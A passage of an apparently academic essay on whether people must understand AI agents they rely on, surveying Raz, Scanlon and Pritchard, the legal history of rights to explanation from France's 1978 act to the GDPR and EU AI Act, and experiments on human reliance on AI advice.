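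Raz argues that people who give an authority's opinion some extra weight but still make up their own minds get worse results than if they simply followed it. Invented figures for the officer show why. Suppose she has to choose between two sellers a hundred times. The agent picks the better one 90 times, she would pick it 70 times, and their mistakes are independent.

- They agree on the better seller 63 times (0.9 × 0.7) and on the worse one 3 times (0.1 × 0.3).
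- They disagree 34 times. The agent is right in 27 of these cases (0.9 × 0.3) and she is right in 7 (0.1 × 0.7).
- If she always follows the agent, she gets 90 right. If she overrules it in half of the disagreements, with no idea which half to choose, she gets 80 right.

Overruling the agent helps only if she can identify a group of disagreements in which she is right more than half the time. If she has no insight into when the agent goes wrong, each correction is more likely to replace a good choice with a bad one than the reverse. Raz also thinks authority can vary by person and subject. An expert on drugs may have no reason to defer to the government about their safety, even if everyone else has reason to. Similarly, an officer who knows castings better than the agent has no reason to defer to it about them.

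Raz writes about practical authority, the right to give commands that people have a duty to obey, and an AI agent has no such right. But in a passage that Kirby quotes, he says that when people follow an authority, take advice or use technical devices, their "ultimate self-reliance is preserved", because their own judgement leads them to do so. This makes his theory the best available defence of deferring to a reliable system that one doesn't understand. On his account, the officer governs herself well by deferring when she has good grounds to, whereas an appeal to convenience would concede that she gives up some control over her life and claim that this is worthwhile.

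The defence does require the officer to know something. Raz says that an authority must be "knowable", meaning that an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter would show that it is legitimate. Kirby asks whether people must also believe it is legitimate, and finds passages in Raz that support each answer. The difference matters if an agent secretly steers the officer toward better orders. She would conform better to her reasons, but her own judgement would have played no part, so Raz could no longer say that she remained self-reliant. To keep that claim, he has to require that she have grounds for trusting the agent, such as a long record or independent tests.

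A good record might not be enough, because the dependence thesis concerns the basis of the agent's choices as well as their quality. The commission violates it even if every casting is sound, because the ranking then rests partly on the supplier's reasons rather than the firm's. To rule this out, the officer, or someone she can trust, needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve. She doesn't need to know how it computes, and she may not need to know the reason for each order.

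Raz makes an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly. He thinks people partly create what is valuable in their lives by committing to projects, causes and relationships. Suppose an agent could predict happy marriages better than people can. A man who married the woman it named might get an excellent match, but he would not have chosen her himself, which matters more than accuracy. Nobody needs to choose castings in this way. The officer's decision to end an eleven-year relationship falls somewhere between these cases, and a firm might reasonably want a person to make it even if the agent would make it well.

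The exception identifies cases where people should not defer to a system, but it doesn't require them to understand the system. The man could ignore the matchmaking agent, but if he wants its advice and still means to decide for himself, he needs its reasons, because he can't weigh a score of 94 against his own feelings about somebody. Raz's theory therefore supports explanation most strongly where a person takes advice about her own life, and most weakly where she delegates a routine task to an agent with a good record and a known goal.

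### Scanlon on why people want to choose

T. M. Scanlon explained in more detail why people want to make decisions that others could make better. In lectures in 1986, and again in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he distinguished three values that choice can have for a person. We can ask whether understanding has the same values.

Choice has instrumental value when it is a good way of getting what one will like. In Scanlon's example, a diner orders for herself because she usually knows her own tastes. This value disappears when she can't read the menu, or when a friend knows the food better. Understanding has a similar value because it helps the officer deal with the agent's mistakes, and this value also shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable.

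Choice has what Scanlon calls representative value when people want the result to express their own taste, thought or feeling. He wants to choose the pictures on his walls and write his own lectures, though an art expert or a talented student might do it better. A present for one's wife loses much of its point if a shop assistant picks it. Understanding seems to have the most value of this kind when an agent acts in someone's name. If the officer signs a letter telling the foundry that its work no longer meets the firm's needs, but has no idea whether that is true, the letter doesn't express her judgement because she hasn't made one. She needs to understand the reasons in the letter, but not how the agent drafted it. She may not want to express anything in a routine order for screws.

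Finally, choice can have symbolic value. Where most people choose their own spouses, a man whose parents arrange his marriage may feel demeaned, because the arrangement suggests that he isn't competent to choose. It need not suggest this where all parents arrange marriages. An explanation can have symbolic value too. If the firm tells its large suppliers why it dropped them and tells the foundry's owner nothing, he can reasonably conclude that the firm thinks less of him. But the slight would end once the firm offered him a reason, whether or not he understood it, and it might never arise in an industry where no buyer gives reasons. So this value comes mainly from being offered an explanation, and it depends on custom.

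The representative and symbolic values could both remain if the agent never made a mistake, because neither depends on getting a better result. Both still depend on what the understanding is for, but some philosophers have argued that understanding is good even for a person who has no use for it and no audience.

### Whether understanding is good in itself

The ancient source for this idea is the first sentence of Aristotle's *Metaphysics*, "All men by nature desire to know", though some scholars prefer to translate the last verb as "understand". Aristotle's evidence is the pleasure that people take in their senses, above all in sight, even when they have nothing to do. He considers people who know why something happens wiser than those who know only that it happens, though he admits that a doctor with experience and no theory often cures more patients than one with theory and no experience.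 He compares manual workers who act without knowing what they do to fire, which burns without knowing it.

Aristotle thus separated the value of understanding from success in practice, as anyone who thinks understanding is valuable as an end must do. But wanting something doesn't show that it is good, and he was thinking of the causes of things in general. He gives no reason to think that people want, or should want, to understand every tool they use.

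Jonathan Kvanvig revived the subject in *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003). He began with Plato's question in the *Meno* of why knowledge is worth more than true opinion, when a true opinion about the road to Larissa will get a traveller there just as surely. Kvanvig concluded that knowledge isn't worth more than the sum of its parts, and that philosophers should turn to understanding. On his account, understanding a subject means grasping how pieces of information about it fit together and explain one another. Someone can know a hundred facts about the Comanche without seeing why they dominated the southern plains for so long. Kvanvig thinks that seeing why adds something valuable that learning more facts would not.

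Duncan Pritchard gave the argument its best-known form in *Knowledge, Understanding and Epistemic Value* (2009).

1. Understanding is a cognitive achievement, which means a success that is due to a person's own cognitive ability.
2. Achievements have final value.
3. So understanding has final value.

People seem to value achievements in this way. An archer who hits the target through skill has done something better than one who hits it because of a lucky gust, even if both arrows land in the same spot. The value depends on how the success came about, so in Korsgaard's terms it is final but not intrinsic.

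Trivial achievements are a problem for premise 2. A healthy person who raises her arm succeeds because of her ability, but hardly anyone would say the world is better for it. Pritchard replies by limiting the premise to achievements that take considerable skill or overcome a real obstacle. Premise 1 then has to be that all understanding is an achievement of this demanding kind, which is doubtful. A man who sees that his lamp is off because he forgot to plug it in understands why it is off, but he needed no great skill to work it out.

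Difficulty doesn't guarantee value either. Suppose an engineer spends a month discovering why the purchasing agent alternates between two sellers of identical screws, and learns nothing else from the answer. Pritchard can say the discovery has some final value, though less than other things the engineer could have done with the month, while a critic can say it has none, because an achievement gets its worth from its aim. The example doesn't settle who is right. But if Pritchard's premise holds only because it allows for very small amounts of value, it can't justify demanding much of the people who build or deploy agents.

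Understanding that comes from being told raises a different difficulty for premise 1, because much of what people learn from others seems to be the speaker's achievement more than theirs. Pritchard describes a man who comes home to find his house on fire and learns from a fire officer that faulty wiring caused it. The man now understands why his house burned down. His young son hears the same words but does not understand, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. The father's understanding depends on his own grasp of electricity, so Pritchard can credit him with an achievement. Alison Hills made a related point about moral questions in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). A person who understands why an act is wrong can explain it in her own words and draw the right conclusion about similar cases, but hearing from a reliable speaker that the act is wrong does not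 usually give her those abilities.

If this is right, a sentence on the procurement officer's screen gives her understanding only if she can connect it with what she knows about suppliers. But the argument also implies, oddly, that a better explanation makes for a smaller achievement, because it leaves less work for the person who receives it. A brilliant teacher's students would then have understanding worth less than that of students who had worked it out from a bad textbook. It seems more plausible that both groups' understanding is equally good, and that the students with the bad textbook deserve more credit for theirs. Anyone who agrees should follow Kvanvig and locate the value in the connected grasp itself. That avoids the problem about teachers but gives up Pritchard's explanation of why the grasp has final value.

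### Something good that nobody may owe

Even if some version of the argument succeeds, it doesn't follow that anyone owes people understanding. Playing the cello well may be good for its own sake, but an employer who doesn't offer cello lessons has wronged nobody. To show that the firm owes the foundry's owner an explanation, we need a further premise about his rights, the firm's promises or the respect it owes him. Neither Kvanvig nor Pritchard was trying to supply one.

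The argument also isn't specific to understanding AI agents. Zhu and colleagues, who cite Pritchard, treat understanding for its own sake as a separate purpose from correcting errors or holding institutions to account. Their example is a person who studies an AI-generated mathematical proof out of curiosity. She may have no interest in the system that produced it. Zhu and colleagues add that a system need not serve every purpose of understanding, and that delegation may be appropriate alongside any of these purposes.

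An officer who values understanding for its own sake could therefore have a good reason not to read the agent's logs. Reading them would take up afternoons she could spend studying metallurgy, Comanche history or Aristotle. If the agent is reliable and frees her time, she may come to understand more of the world than she did before, even though she would not understand why the agent dropped the foundry.

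## From the first critics of computing to a legal right to explanation, 1976 to 2026

Since the 1970s, critics of computing and then lawmakers have argued that an organisation that uses machines to make decisions about people owes those people some account of the decisions. They mostly feared that nobody would be able to challenge errors and that officials would stop using their own judgement, and they seldom claimed that understanding was good in itself.

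### Weizenbaum's two warnings

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks into questions. People confided in it, and some psychiatrists hoped that similar programs could treat patients. These reactions alarmed Weizenbaum, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, even if computers could make them. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, lists law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning among his examples.

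Weizenbaum thought that judging a person takes more than calculation, because a judge draws on what she has learned by living a human life. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had asked what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called the question a "monstrous obscenity". He would still want a human judge even if a computer clearly explained every sentence it passed.

Weizenbaum also warned about programs that nobody understands any longer. *Science and the Compulsive Programmer* (Weizenbaum, 1976), an extract from the book, describes the programmer as the sole lawgiver of a universe he has created. But teams write large systems over many years, other programmers patch them, and the original programmers leave. The organisation then follows rules that none of its members can state. Weizenbaum feared that nobody would dare to change these rules, because any change might break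 the system, and that nobody would answer for the results. Ronni Rosenberg's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, also credits Weizenbaum and argues that the incomprehensibility of systems is closely connected with the need to trust them.

In 1976, someone with enough patience could have worked out what most code did. The St Andrews slide uses a harder case, the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A person may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move.

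Many AI researchers disliked the book. One of them, Benjamin Kuipers, thought it raised important concerns but obscured them with "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against his field.

### The French act of 1978

French officials had raised similar concerns a little earlier. In 1974 the press attacked SAFARI, a plan to use a single identifying number across all public files, and the government appointed a commission on computing and freedom. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few violations of freedom but several risks. One was that computers had a reputation for never making mistakes. A computer can apply flawless logic to false data or a biased rule, and the people who use it usually have an interest in invoking its authority. The commission welcomed computers as an aid to decisions, but thought that letting them judge human situations alone would be an abdication.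 It also asked whether a business owner could feel entirely free if a bank refused him credit using a program he didn't know and data he couldn't check.

The commission also worried about the decision-maker. An official who relies on a complex model usually can't analyze it, so he has only common sense to judge it by, and real power may pass to the specialists who built it. The commission wanted those specialists to disclose their data and every step of their reasoning. It also proposed that works councils, which represent employees, be able to consult a computing expert at the firm's expense. The procurement officer is in much the same position as the official, although her system acts as well as advises.

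The act that followed dealt mainly with the people affected by computing. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became law in January 1978. Article 1 requires computing to serve every citizen and to respect human identity, human rights, privacy and liberty. Article 2 barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile, and public bodies and private firms from using such a profile as the only basis for an assessment. Article 3 gives everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when the results are used against them.

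Article 2 therefore protects human involvement, and Article 3 gives people access to reasons. According to another Sénat document from the same session, one of the fears behind the act was that computing alone could produce a stereotyped image of a person that contradicted what he was really like. This is partly a fear of error, but it also resembles the foundry owner's complaint that the firm treated him like a row in a table.

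### The directive of 1995

The European Parliament and Council adopted similar protections for the European Union in *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995). Article 15, as CR-online quotes it, gave people the right not to be subject to a decision that had legal or other significant effects and was based "solely on automated processing" of data meant to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 12 let them learn the logic involved in such decisions.

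In 1990 the European Commission wanted to protect people's interest in taking part in important decisions about them, a form of control they would lose if an institution looked only at their "data shadow". By 1992 the drafters also feared that a computer's result would look so objective that the human decision-maker would give it too much weight and abdicate his responsibility. An employer, for example, was not to reject an applicant solely because of a computerised psychological test. The restriction did not apply when a cash machine refused to pay out because a customer had passed her credit limit, since the machine applied a rule without assessing her personality.

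The word "solely" left a large gap, because if a clerk looked at a score and approved it, the firm could argue that a person had made the decision. A 2014 study by the French Council of State, cited in a question recorded by the Assemblée nationale, recommended confirming that human intervention must be real, not merely formal. The right to learn the logic was also weak. In 2014, Germany's highest civil court allowed the credit agency SCHUFA to keep its scoring formula secret from a woman who had been unable to get a loan.

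### The GDPR and the dispute of 2017

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, kept the same structure. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. When a firm relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

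The reasons given in the GDPR's preamble include people's control over their own data, their ability to check that processing is lawful, and the need to reduce errors and discrimination. Article 88 requires national rules on employees' data to safeguard dignity. The preamble also mentions a right to "an explanation of the decision reached", but a preamble only guides interpretation and doesn't create rights. The European Parliament had voted in 2014 to put a right to explanation into the binding text, but the final version left it out.

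In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi (2017) argued that under the GDPR people had only a right to be informed about how a system generally works, not a right to the reasons for a particular decision. The GDPR uses the phrase "the logic involved" both for the notices that firms must give when they collect data and for the right of access in Article 15. A firm sends the notice before it has decided anything, so the notice can only describe the system in general. They concluded that the phrase has the same meaning in Article 15, though they would have welcomed a stronger right.

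Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that people can request access after a decision, and that information is meaningful only if it helps an ordinary person use her rights. They also doubted that one can separate explaining the system from explaining the decision. Suppose a lender awards 40 points for a steady job, 30 for no missed payments and 20 for a settled address, and requires 60. An applicant who has no steady job but meets the other two conditions can work out that she scored 50 and that a steady job would have taken her to 90, so the general rule explains her refusal. This argument is weaker for a model with thousands of inputs, because a full description might let an engineer reproduce the result, but the applicant couldn't.

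Neither side had settled what an explanation must contain. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that "an opaque system made the decision" is meaningful information and in a way answers the question of why, but is useless to most people. She proposes that an explanation should identify facts without which the decision would have been different, chosen to suit the person's purpose. A loan applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what she can change, while someone checking for discrimination needs to know how the lender treats other groups. Like Kate Vredenburgh, who defends a moral right to explanation, Taylor holds that the case for any such right must be strong enough to justify the burden of providing explanations.

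### What people made of different explanations

Reuben Binns and colleagues (2018) investigated how people react to the kinds of explanation that the GDPR might require. In *"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"*, they presented participants with invented cases in which a computer decided, for example, on a loan, a promotion or an insurance premium. They used four styles of explanation:

- how strongly each factor counted for or against the person
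- how much a factor would have to change to alter the result
- a similar case from the system's data, with its outcome
- how often people in the same demographic categories received each outcome

Nineteen participants discussed the cases in a laboratory. Online, 325 people each saw one style of explanation throughout, while another 65 saw several. The style made a clear difference only to people who saw several, and they tended to judge the similar-case explanations less fair. For people who saw a single style, the type of decision mattered more. Laboratory participants complained of arbitrary rules, of generalising from other people, and of indignity, and one remark about indignity became the paper's title.

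So explaining a decision can provoke a complaint about dignity as well as answer one. A borrower who learns that the lender refused her because of a stranger's missed payments may feel worse than before. But the participants rated imaginary decisions, and their ratings don't measure how well they understood the system. Nor do the ratings show whether anyone was wronged, since a lender can make customers feel respected by lying to them. The ratings do show that people think about dignity when they judge such decisions. A theory of dignity should be able to explain this, even if it concludes that some of those people are mistaken.

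Later work supports parts of this picture without repeating the experiment exactly. In *Explaining Models*, Jonathan Dodge and colleagues (2019) used the same four styles and asked about 160 online workers to judge a system that predicted reoffending. They too found that people considered some styles less fair, and that different styles helped people notice different kinds of unfairness. In *AI Decision Making with Dignity?*, Sarah Bankins and colleagues (2022) asked workers to imagine personnel decisions made by a human or an AI system. Workers generally felt that the human treated them with more respect, but on some measures they preferred good news from the AI system to bad news from the human. Whether people feel respected therefore depends partly on whether the decision is in their favor.

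### The law in 2026

The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the 2017 dispute in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Article 15 entitles such a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step is not enough, because she could not readily understand it, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

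This judgment comes closer to protecting understanding than the earlier laws did, because the court required explanations to be intelligible. But the court required this mainly to help people contest decisions, which supports the means view. PANELFIT's *Focussing on profiling issues*, a guide to data protection, similarly treats explanations as a way for people to decide whether to request human intervention and on what grounds.

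The right still applies only to automated decisions. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. In an analysis of the judgment, De Cooman identifies disputes over what counts as a decision in a process with several stages and how much human review takes a decision outside Article 22.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 reduces this problem because it also covers decisions in which a person has the final say. It applies when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to make a decision that significantly affects someone and that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August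 2026. But an amending law known as the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review, and postponed the duties for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 depends on the high-risk category, so people probably can't make much use of it before then.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 goes further for people who find work through an app, such as couriers and drivers. Member states must write it into national law by 2 December 2026. These workers will then be entitled to a spoken or written explanation of any significant decision that an automated system made or supported. The platform must also provide a contact person who is competent and authorized to discuss the reasons. If it suspends an account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons, and it must answer a request for review within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend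 or close an account. Workers' representatives may consult an expert, whom larger platforms must pay for, much as the French commission proposed in 1975.

### The people these laws leave out

The foundry's owner would probably get little from these laws. The GDPR protects data about people, so it gives no right to an explanation to a foundry that is a company, and the AI Act doesn't list choosing suppliers as a high-risk use. He also doesn't work through a platform. Yet the French commission used a business owner as its example of someone facing an unexplained refusal.

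The officer's position is more unusual, because the firm's agent isn't deciding anything about her. She approves its orders, so under most of these laws she is the human whose involvement protects someone else. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to let the people who oversee them understand their abilities and limits and interpret their output, but this requirement doesn't cover an ordinary purchasing agent. Even where it applies, its purpose is to prevent harm to health, safety and rights, not to ensure that the overseer can vouch for what she signs.

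French public law comes closest to requiring decision-makers to understand the systems they use. In a parliamentary question, the deputy Philippe Le Ray quoted a planned rule that became law in 2016. It requires public bodies to tell people when an individual decision rests on an algorithm and to provide the algorithm's rules on request. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council added that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm unless it controls the system well enough to explain in detail how it handled the person's case. This rules out relying solely on systems that change their own rules without the authority's approval. But the duty belongs to the authority, which could meet it through a specialist even if the official who signs the decision doesn't understand the system.

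Someone who uses an agent in private life has even less to rely on. If her agent books a poor flight or sends her landlord a rude email, no organisation has refused her anything. She gave the instruction, and the landlord will treat the email as hers. She can ask the agent's provider what personal data it holds about her. But the right to an explanation was designed for people who receive decisions, and in the email example that person is the landlord.

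## The objection that accuracy is enough, 2019 to 2026

The laws of the past fifty years are based on the idea that people gain something from learning the reasons for decisions about them. Since 2019 several philosophers have asked whether those reasons are worth having if providing them makes decisions less accurate. They argue that people should use an opaque system if it makes fewer mistakes than an understandable one, especially where mistakes do serious harm.

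### Medicine without explanations

The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium helps steady patients' moods after half a century of using it. They had good reason to use both drugs because experience had shown that they worked. Relying on theory has sometimes been worse for patients. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as they could from women with breast cancer because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials proved them wrong.

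London concludes that where doctors know little about causes, they shouldn't prefer explainable systems to more accurate ones. If they did, some patients would go undiagnosed and others would have tests they didn't need. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, the philosopher Buijsman (2026) compares this argument with John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, which holds that a procedure is just if it leads to the right result often enough. The usual example is a criminal trial. Courts sometimes convict innocent people, but defence lawyers, impartial judges and the presentation of evidence make this rarer.

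A well-known case seems to count against London. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which kept them alive. A doctor who used the score to decide whom to send home could have killed someone, so the researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the weight given to asthma. London replies that the network's prediction was right for patients who get the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs that care. He therefore wants regulators to restrict each system to tasks on which tests have shown it to be accurate.

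That answer works well for a hospital that knows in advance how it will use a score. It works less well for the procurement officer's AI agent, which interprets its own instructions and may answer a question nobody tested it on.

London also thinks professionals resist accurate systems for a bad reason. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he says they routinely overestimate their own skill at diagnosis and prediction and underestimate statistical methods.

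The objection matters only where people have to choose between accuracy and explanation, which may be less often than it implies. Buijsman cites four studies that found no clear trade-off between the two. But nobody has yet built a transparent model that can do everything the language models inside purchasing agents can do, so people still have to choose when they use agents.

### Reliability without transparency

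Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, explain in more detail what makes a system reliable. They defend a position called computational reliabilism. On this view, a doctor may believe the output of an opaque system, such as a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy, if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They draw on four kinds of evidence for this:

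- comparisons of the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- checks on whether a result reflects the core of the model or some quirk in how its makers simplified the problem
- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts in the field

The last of these excludes some systems that do well on technical tests. Buijsman's example is a program that gives people a criminality score based on photographs of their faces. Its scores might match the test data closely, but experts know that the shape of a person's face does not predict criminality.

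Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools solve the problem. A second program might produce a heatmap of the parts of a skin image that led the first program to diagnose cancer. It may be just as hard to survey as the first, so the doctor now has to trust two programs. She could test the heatmap by checking whether altering the highlighted parts changes the diagnosis. But she would then be relying on tests, as Durán and Jongsma recommend, and she could have tested the diagnosis directly.

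Their conclusion is more modest than their title suggests. They hold that reliability justifies a doctor in believing a result, but call it "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on it. For instance, a system may correctly detect that a premature baby is at high risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both believe the prediction but disagree about which risk to take. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) focus on this difference between believing a result and acting on it, and still see reasons for fear.

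A reliable forecast that the foundry will deliver late does not settle whether to drop it after eleven years. The officer also needs to know her options and what each would cost, which she can learn without knowing how the system made the forecast. Durán and Jongsma make a similar point about patients. A system that recommends only the treatment most likely to prolong life can override a patient who cares more about avoiding pain, but they blame this on the lack of choice rather than opacity. A system could rank several treatments and still be opaque.

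Maya Krishnan (2020) argued more generally against requiring systems to be interpretable. In Buijsman's account, Krishnan considers three purposes that interpretability might serve. The first is to justify a person's belief in the output, and here she too appeals to reliability. The second is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan replies that an organisation can find bias by comparing the system's results for different groups, and can correct it without knowing how the model works. The third is to help people combine their own judgement with the system's when the two conflict. She suggests that people need only know which features the system took into account to do this.

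*No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) gives some support to her reply about discrimination. In this experiment, 528 people screened resumes with advice from simulated models that had racial preferences, and the paper concludes that biased recommendations limit human agency. If reviewers tend to go along with a system's bias, comparing the results for each group may reveal a problem that no reviewer noticed. But such a comparison requires many cases, so it can't show whether the decision about one rejected applicant, or one foundry, was fair. Krishnan's suggestion about combining judgements is a claim about how people behave, and psychologists have since tested it.

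### Whether people explain themselves any better

Some objectors add that critics of opaque systems apply a double standard. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, John Zerilli and colleagues worry that people expect too much transparency from automated decisions because they overestimate how transparent human ones are. Psychologists have shown how wrong people can be about their own reasons. In one experiment, researchers asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly swapped the pictures, and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice the swap and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience could be just as mistaken.

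The philosopher Uwe Peters replies in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that giving a reason affects what a person does next. When the recruiter cites lack of experience, she commits herself to treating experience as important, and her colleagues will criticise her if she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day. So she tends to make later decisions that fit her stated reason, even if it wasn't what moved her the first time. Later experiments support this. When people saw the same two faces again, they kept choosing the one they had defended rather than the one they had originally picked. In another experiment, researchers tricked people into believing they had taken the opposite side on a policy. Many still held the new opinion a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

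A program that explains another program's output doesn't affect that output. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity. A second program wrongly attributes the predictions to age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices and corrects it.

Peters claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent. Even then, the recruiter's consistency helps future applicants more than the one she has already rejected, who still doesn't know her real reasons. The contrast between humans and AI may also be less sharp for agents than for the systems Peters discusses, in which a separate program writes the explanation. An agent built on a language model can keep its stated reasons in its notes, where they may influence its later steps. But the officer would be unwise to assume that the agent will stick to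 those reasons the way a recruiter would when her colleagues are watching.

### Accurate systems in the hands of people

In the main reply to the objectors, Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. Hospitals and employers rarely let a system make high-stakes decisions by itself. Usually a person sees its output and then decides. The system's accuracy carries over to her decisions only if she follows it when it is right, and she can improve on it only by overruling it when it is wrong. Researchers call this pattern of following and overruling appropriate reliance.

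Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, measure it in experiments where people answer a question, see the system's advice and answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers that people corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met with right advice.
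- Relative self-reliance = right first answers that people kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met with wrong advice.

Someone who always obeys the system scores 1 on AI reliance and 0 on self-reliance, while someone who always ignores it scores the reverse. Appropriate reliance means scoring high on both.

In one experiment, 200 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Buijsman reports that a control group, paid extra for each correct answer, got 55.5% right without assistance and 53.9% right with advice from a system that was 86% accurate. Buijsman attributes this result to the group keeping their own answers 72% of the time when they disagreed with the system.

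Stubbornness could explain why people gained little from the advice, but not why their accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. If the system was right about 86% of the reviews they saw, and its mistakes were unrelated to theirs, changing their answers in a random 28% of disagreements would have raised their accuracy to about 64%. To fall to 53.9% with the same number of changes, they would have had to abandon more than nine in ten of the right answers that the system disputed, and correct only about one in seven of their wrong ones. It seems likelier that 86% was the system's general accuracy, and that it did worse on the reviews in the experiment. Similarly, in *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), the model mislabelled 8 of the 20 hotel reviews that participants saw, although a simple model had reached about 87% accuracy on this kind of task in an earlier study. The drop is therefore weak evidence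 that people waste the advice of a system that is right 86% of the time.

In a 2019 study by Ming Yin and colleagues, what people were told about a model's accuracy barely affected how often they agreed with it. According to Buijsman, people told that the model was 95% accurate agreed with it 81% of the time, and people told that it was 60% accurate still agreed 75% of the time.

People can also rely too much on a good system. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, developed a formal model in which people put in less effort as a system improves, and tested it in a 2022 field experiment. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 resumes each. Harvard's summary says that the job was in software engineering and that he randomly assigned the recruiters to different conditions. Ethan Mollick, quoted in Collins's *Human-AI collaboration* (2024), says they had to judge the applicants'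 mathematical ability. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' judgements against the applicants' test scores.

Buijsman reports that recruiters with an 85% accurate system spent less time on the task, clicked less, and did worse overall than those with a 75% accurate one. Experienced recruiters did better than inexperienced ones with the less accurate system, because they were more likely to think for themselves, but did worse than them with the more accurate one.

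Objectors can accept this result and argue that if recruiters spoil the work of a good system, the system should choose alone. Buijsman's argument applies where a person stands between the system and the result, as the law often requires in high-risk settings. The officer's agent already places small orders without her, so her habits of reliance don't affect those orders. But a firm needs to know how accurate the system is before removing the person, and Buijsman notes that accuracy is hard to define for social and evaluative decisions. Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgements with test scores, but there is no similar measure for deciding whether to keep a foundry.

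The experiment also doesn't show whether explanations would have kept the recruiters alert. A plausible explanation could have reassured them and made them even less careful. Something like this may have happened when 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group worked with GPT-4. On a business problem for which the model lacked some context, consultants who used it did 23% worse than those who didn't. Those given a short training session on how to use it did 29% worse, compared with 16% for those who used it without training.

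### What explanations do to decisions

Buijsman admits that common explanation methods do little to improve decisions. In the studies he cites, scores for each feature and statements of what would have changed the result did little to improve how people relied on the system or how well they performed overall. This counts against Krishnan's suggestion that people can combine their own judgement with a system's output once they know which features it used.

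People may even get more from a plain statement of accuracy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier experiment with hotel reviews and finds that telling people how accurate the model was helped them more than heatmaps did. They became better at recognising the cases in which the model outperformed people. This result supports the objectors' view that a good record is what people need.

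All these experiments used older systems than those of 2026, and most of the systems only classified things. Language models can explain their advice in ordinary sentences, which people might find more useful than scores and heatmaps. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), such explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when the advice was broken down by type of data. But people did not override wrong advice more often. They did so 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations affected people's willingness to follow right and wrong advice similarly, so there is no sign they helped people tell the two apart. Even so, following a system more often improves decisions if the system is usually right.

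*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes two other experiments with language models. In one, explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources or the explanations were visibly inconsistent. In the other experiment, three measures reduced over-reliance in some settings but generally didn't get people to rely on the system appropriately, and some people became more confident after relying on it inappropriately.

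The difference between explanations and evidence also appears in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). People who used the system's explanations tended to trust it more, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to trust it less. These links were fairly weak, and distrust may have led people to check the evidence. One participant said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

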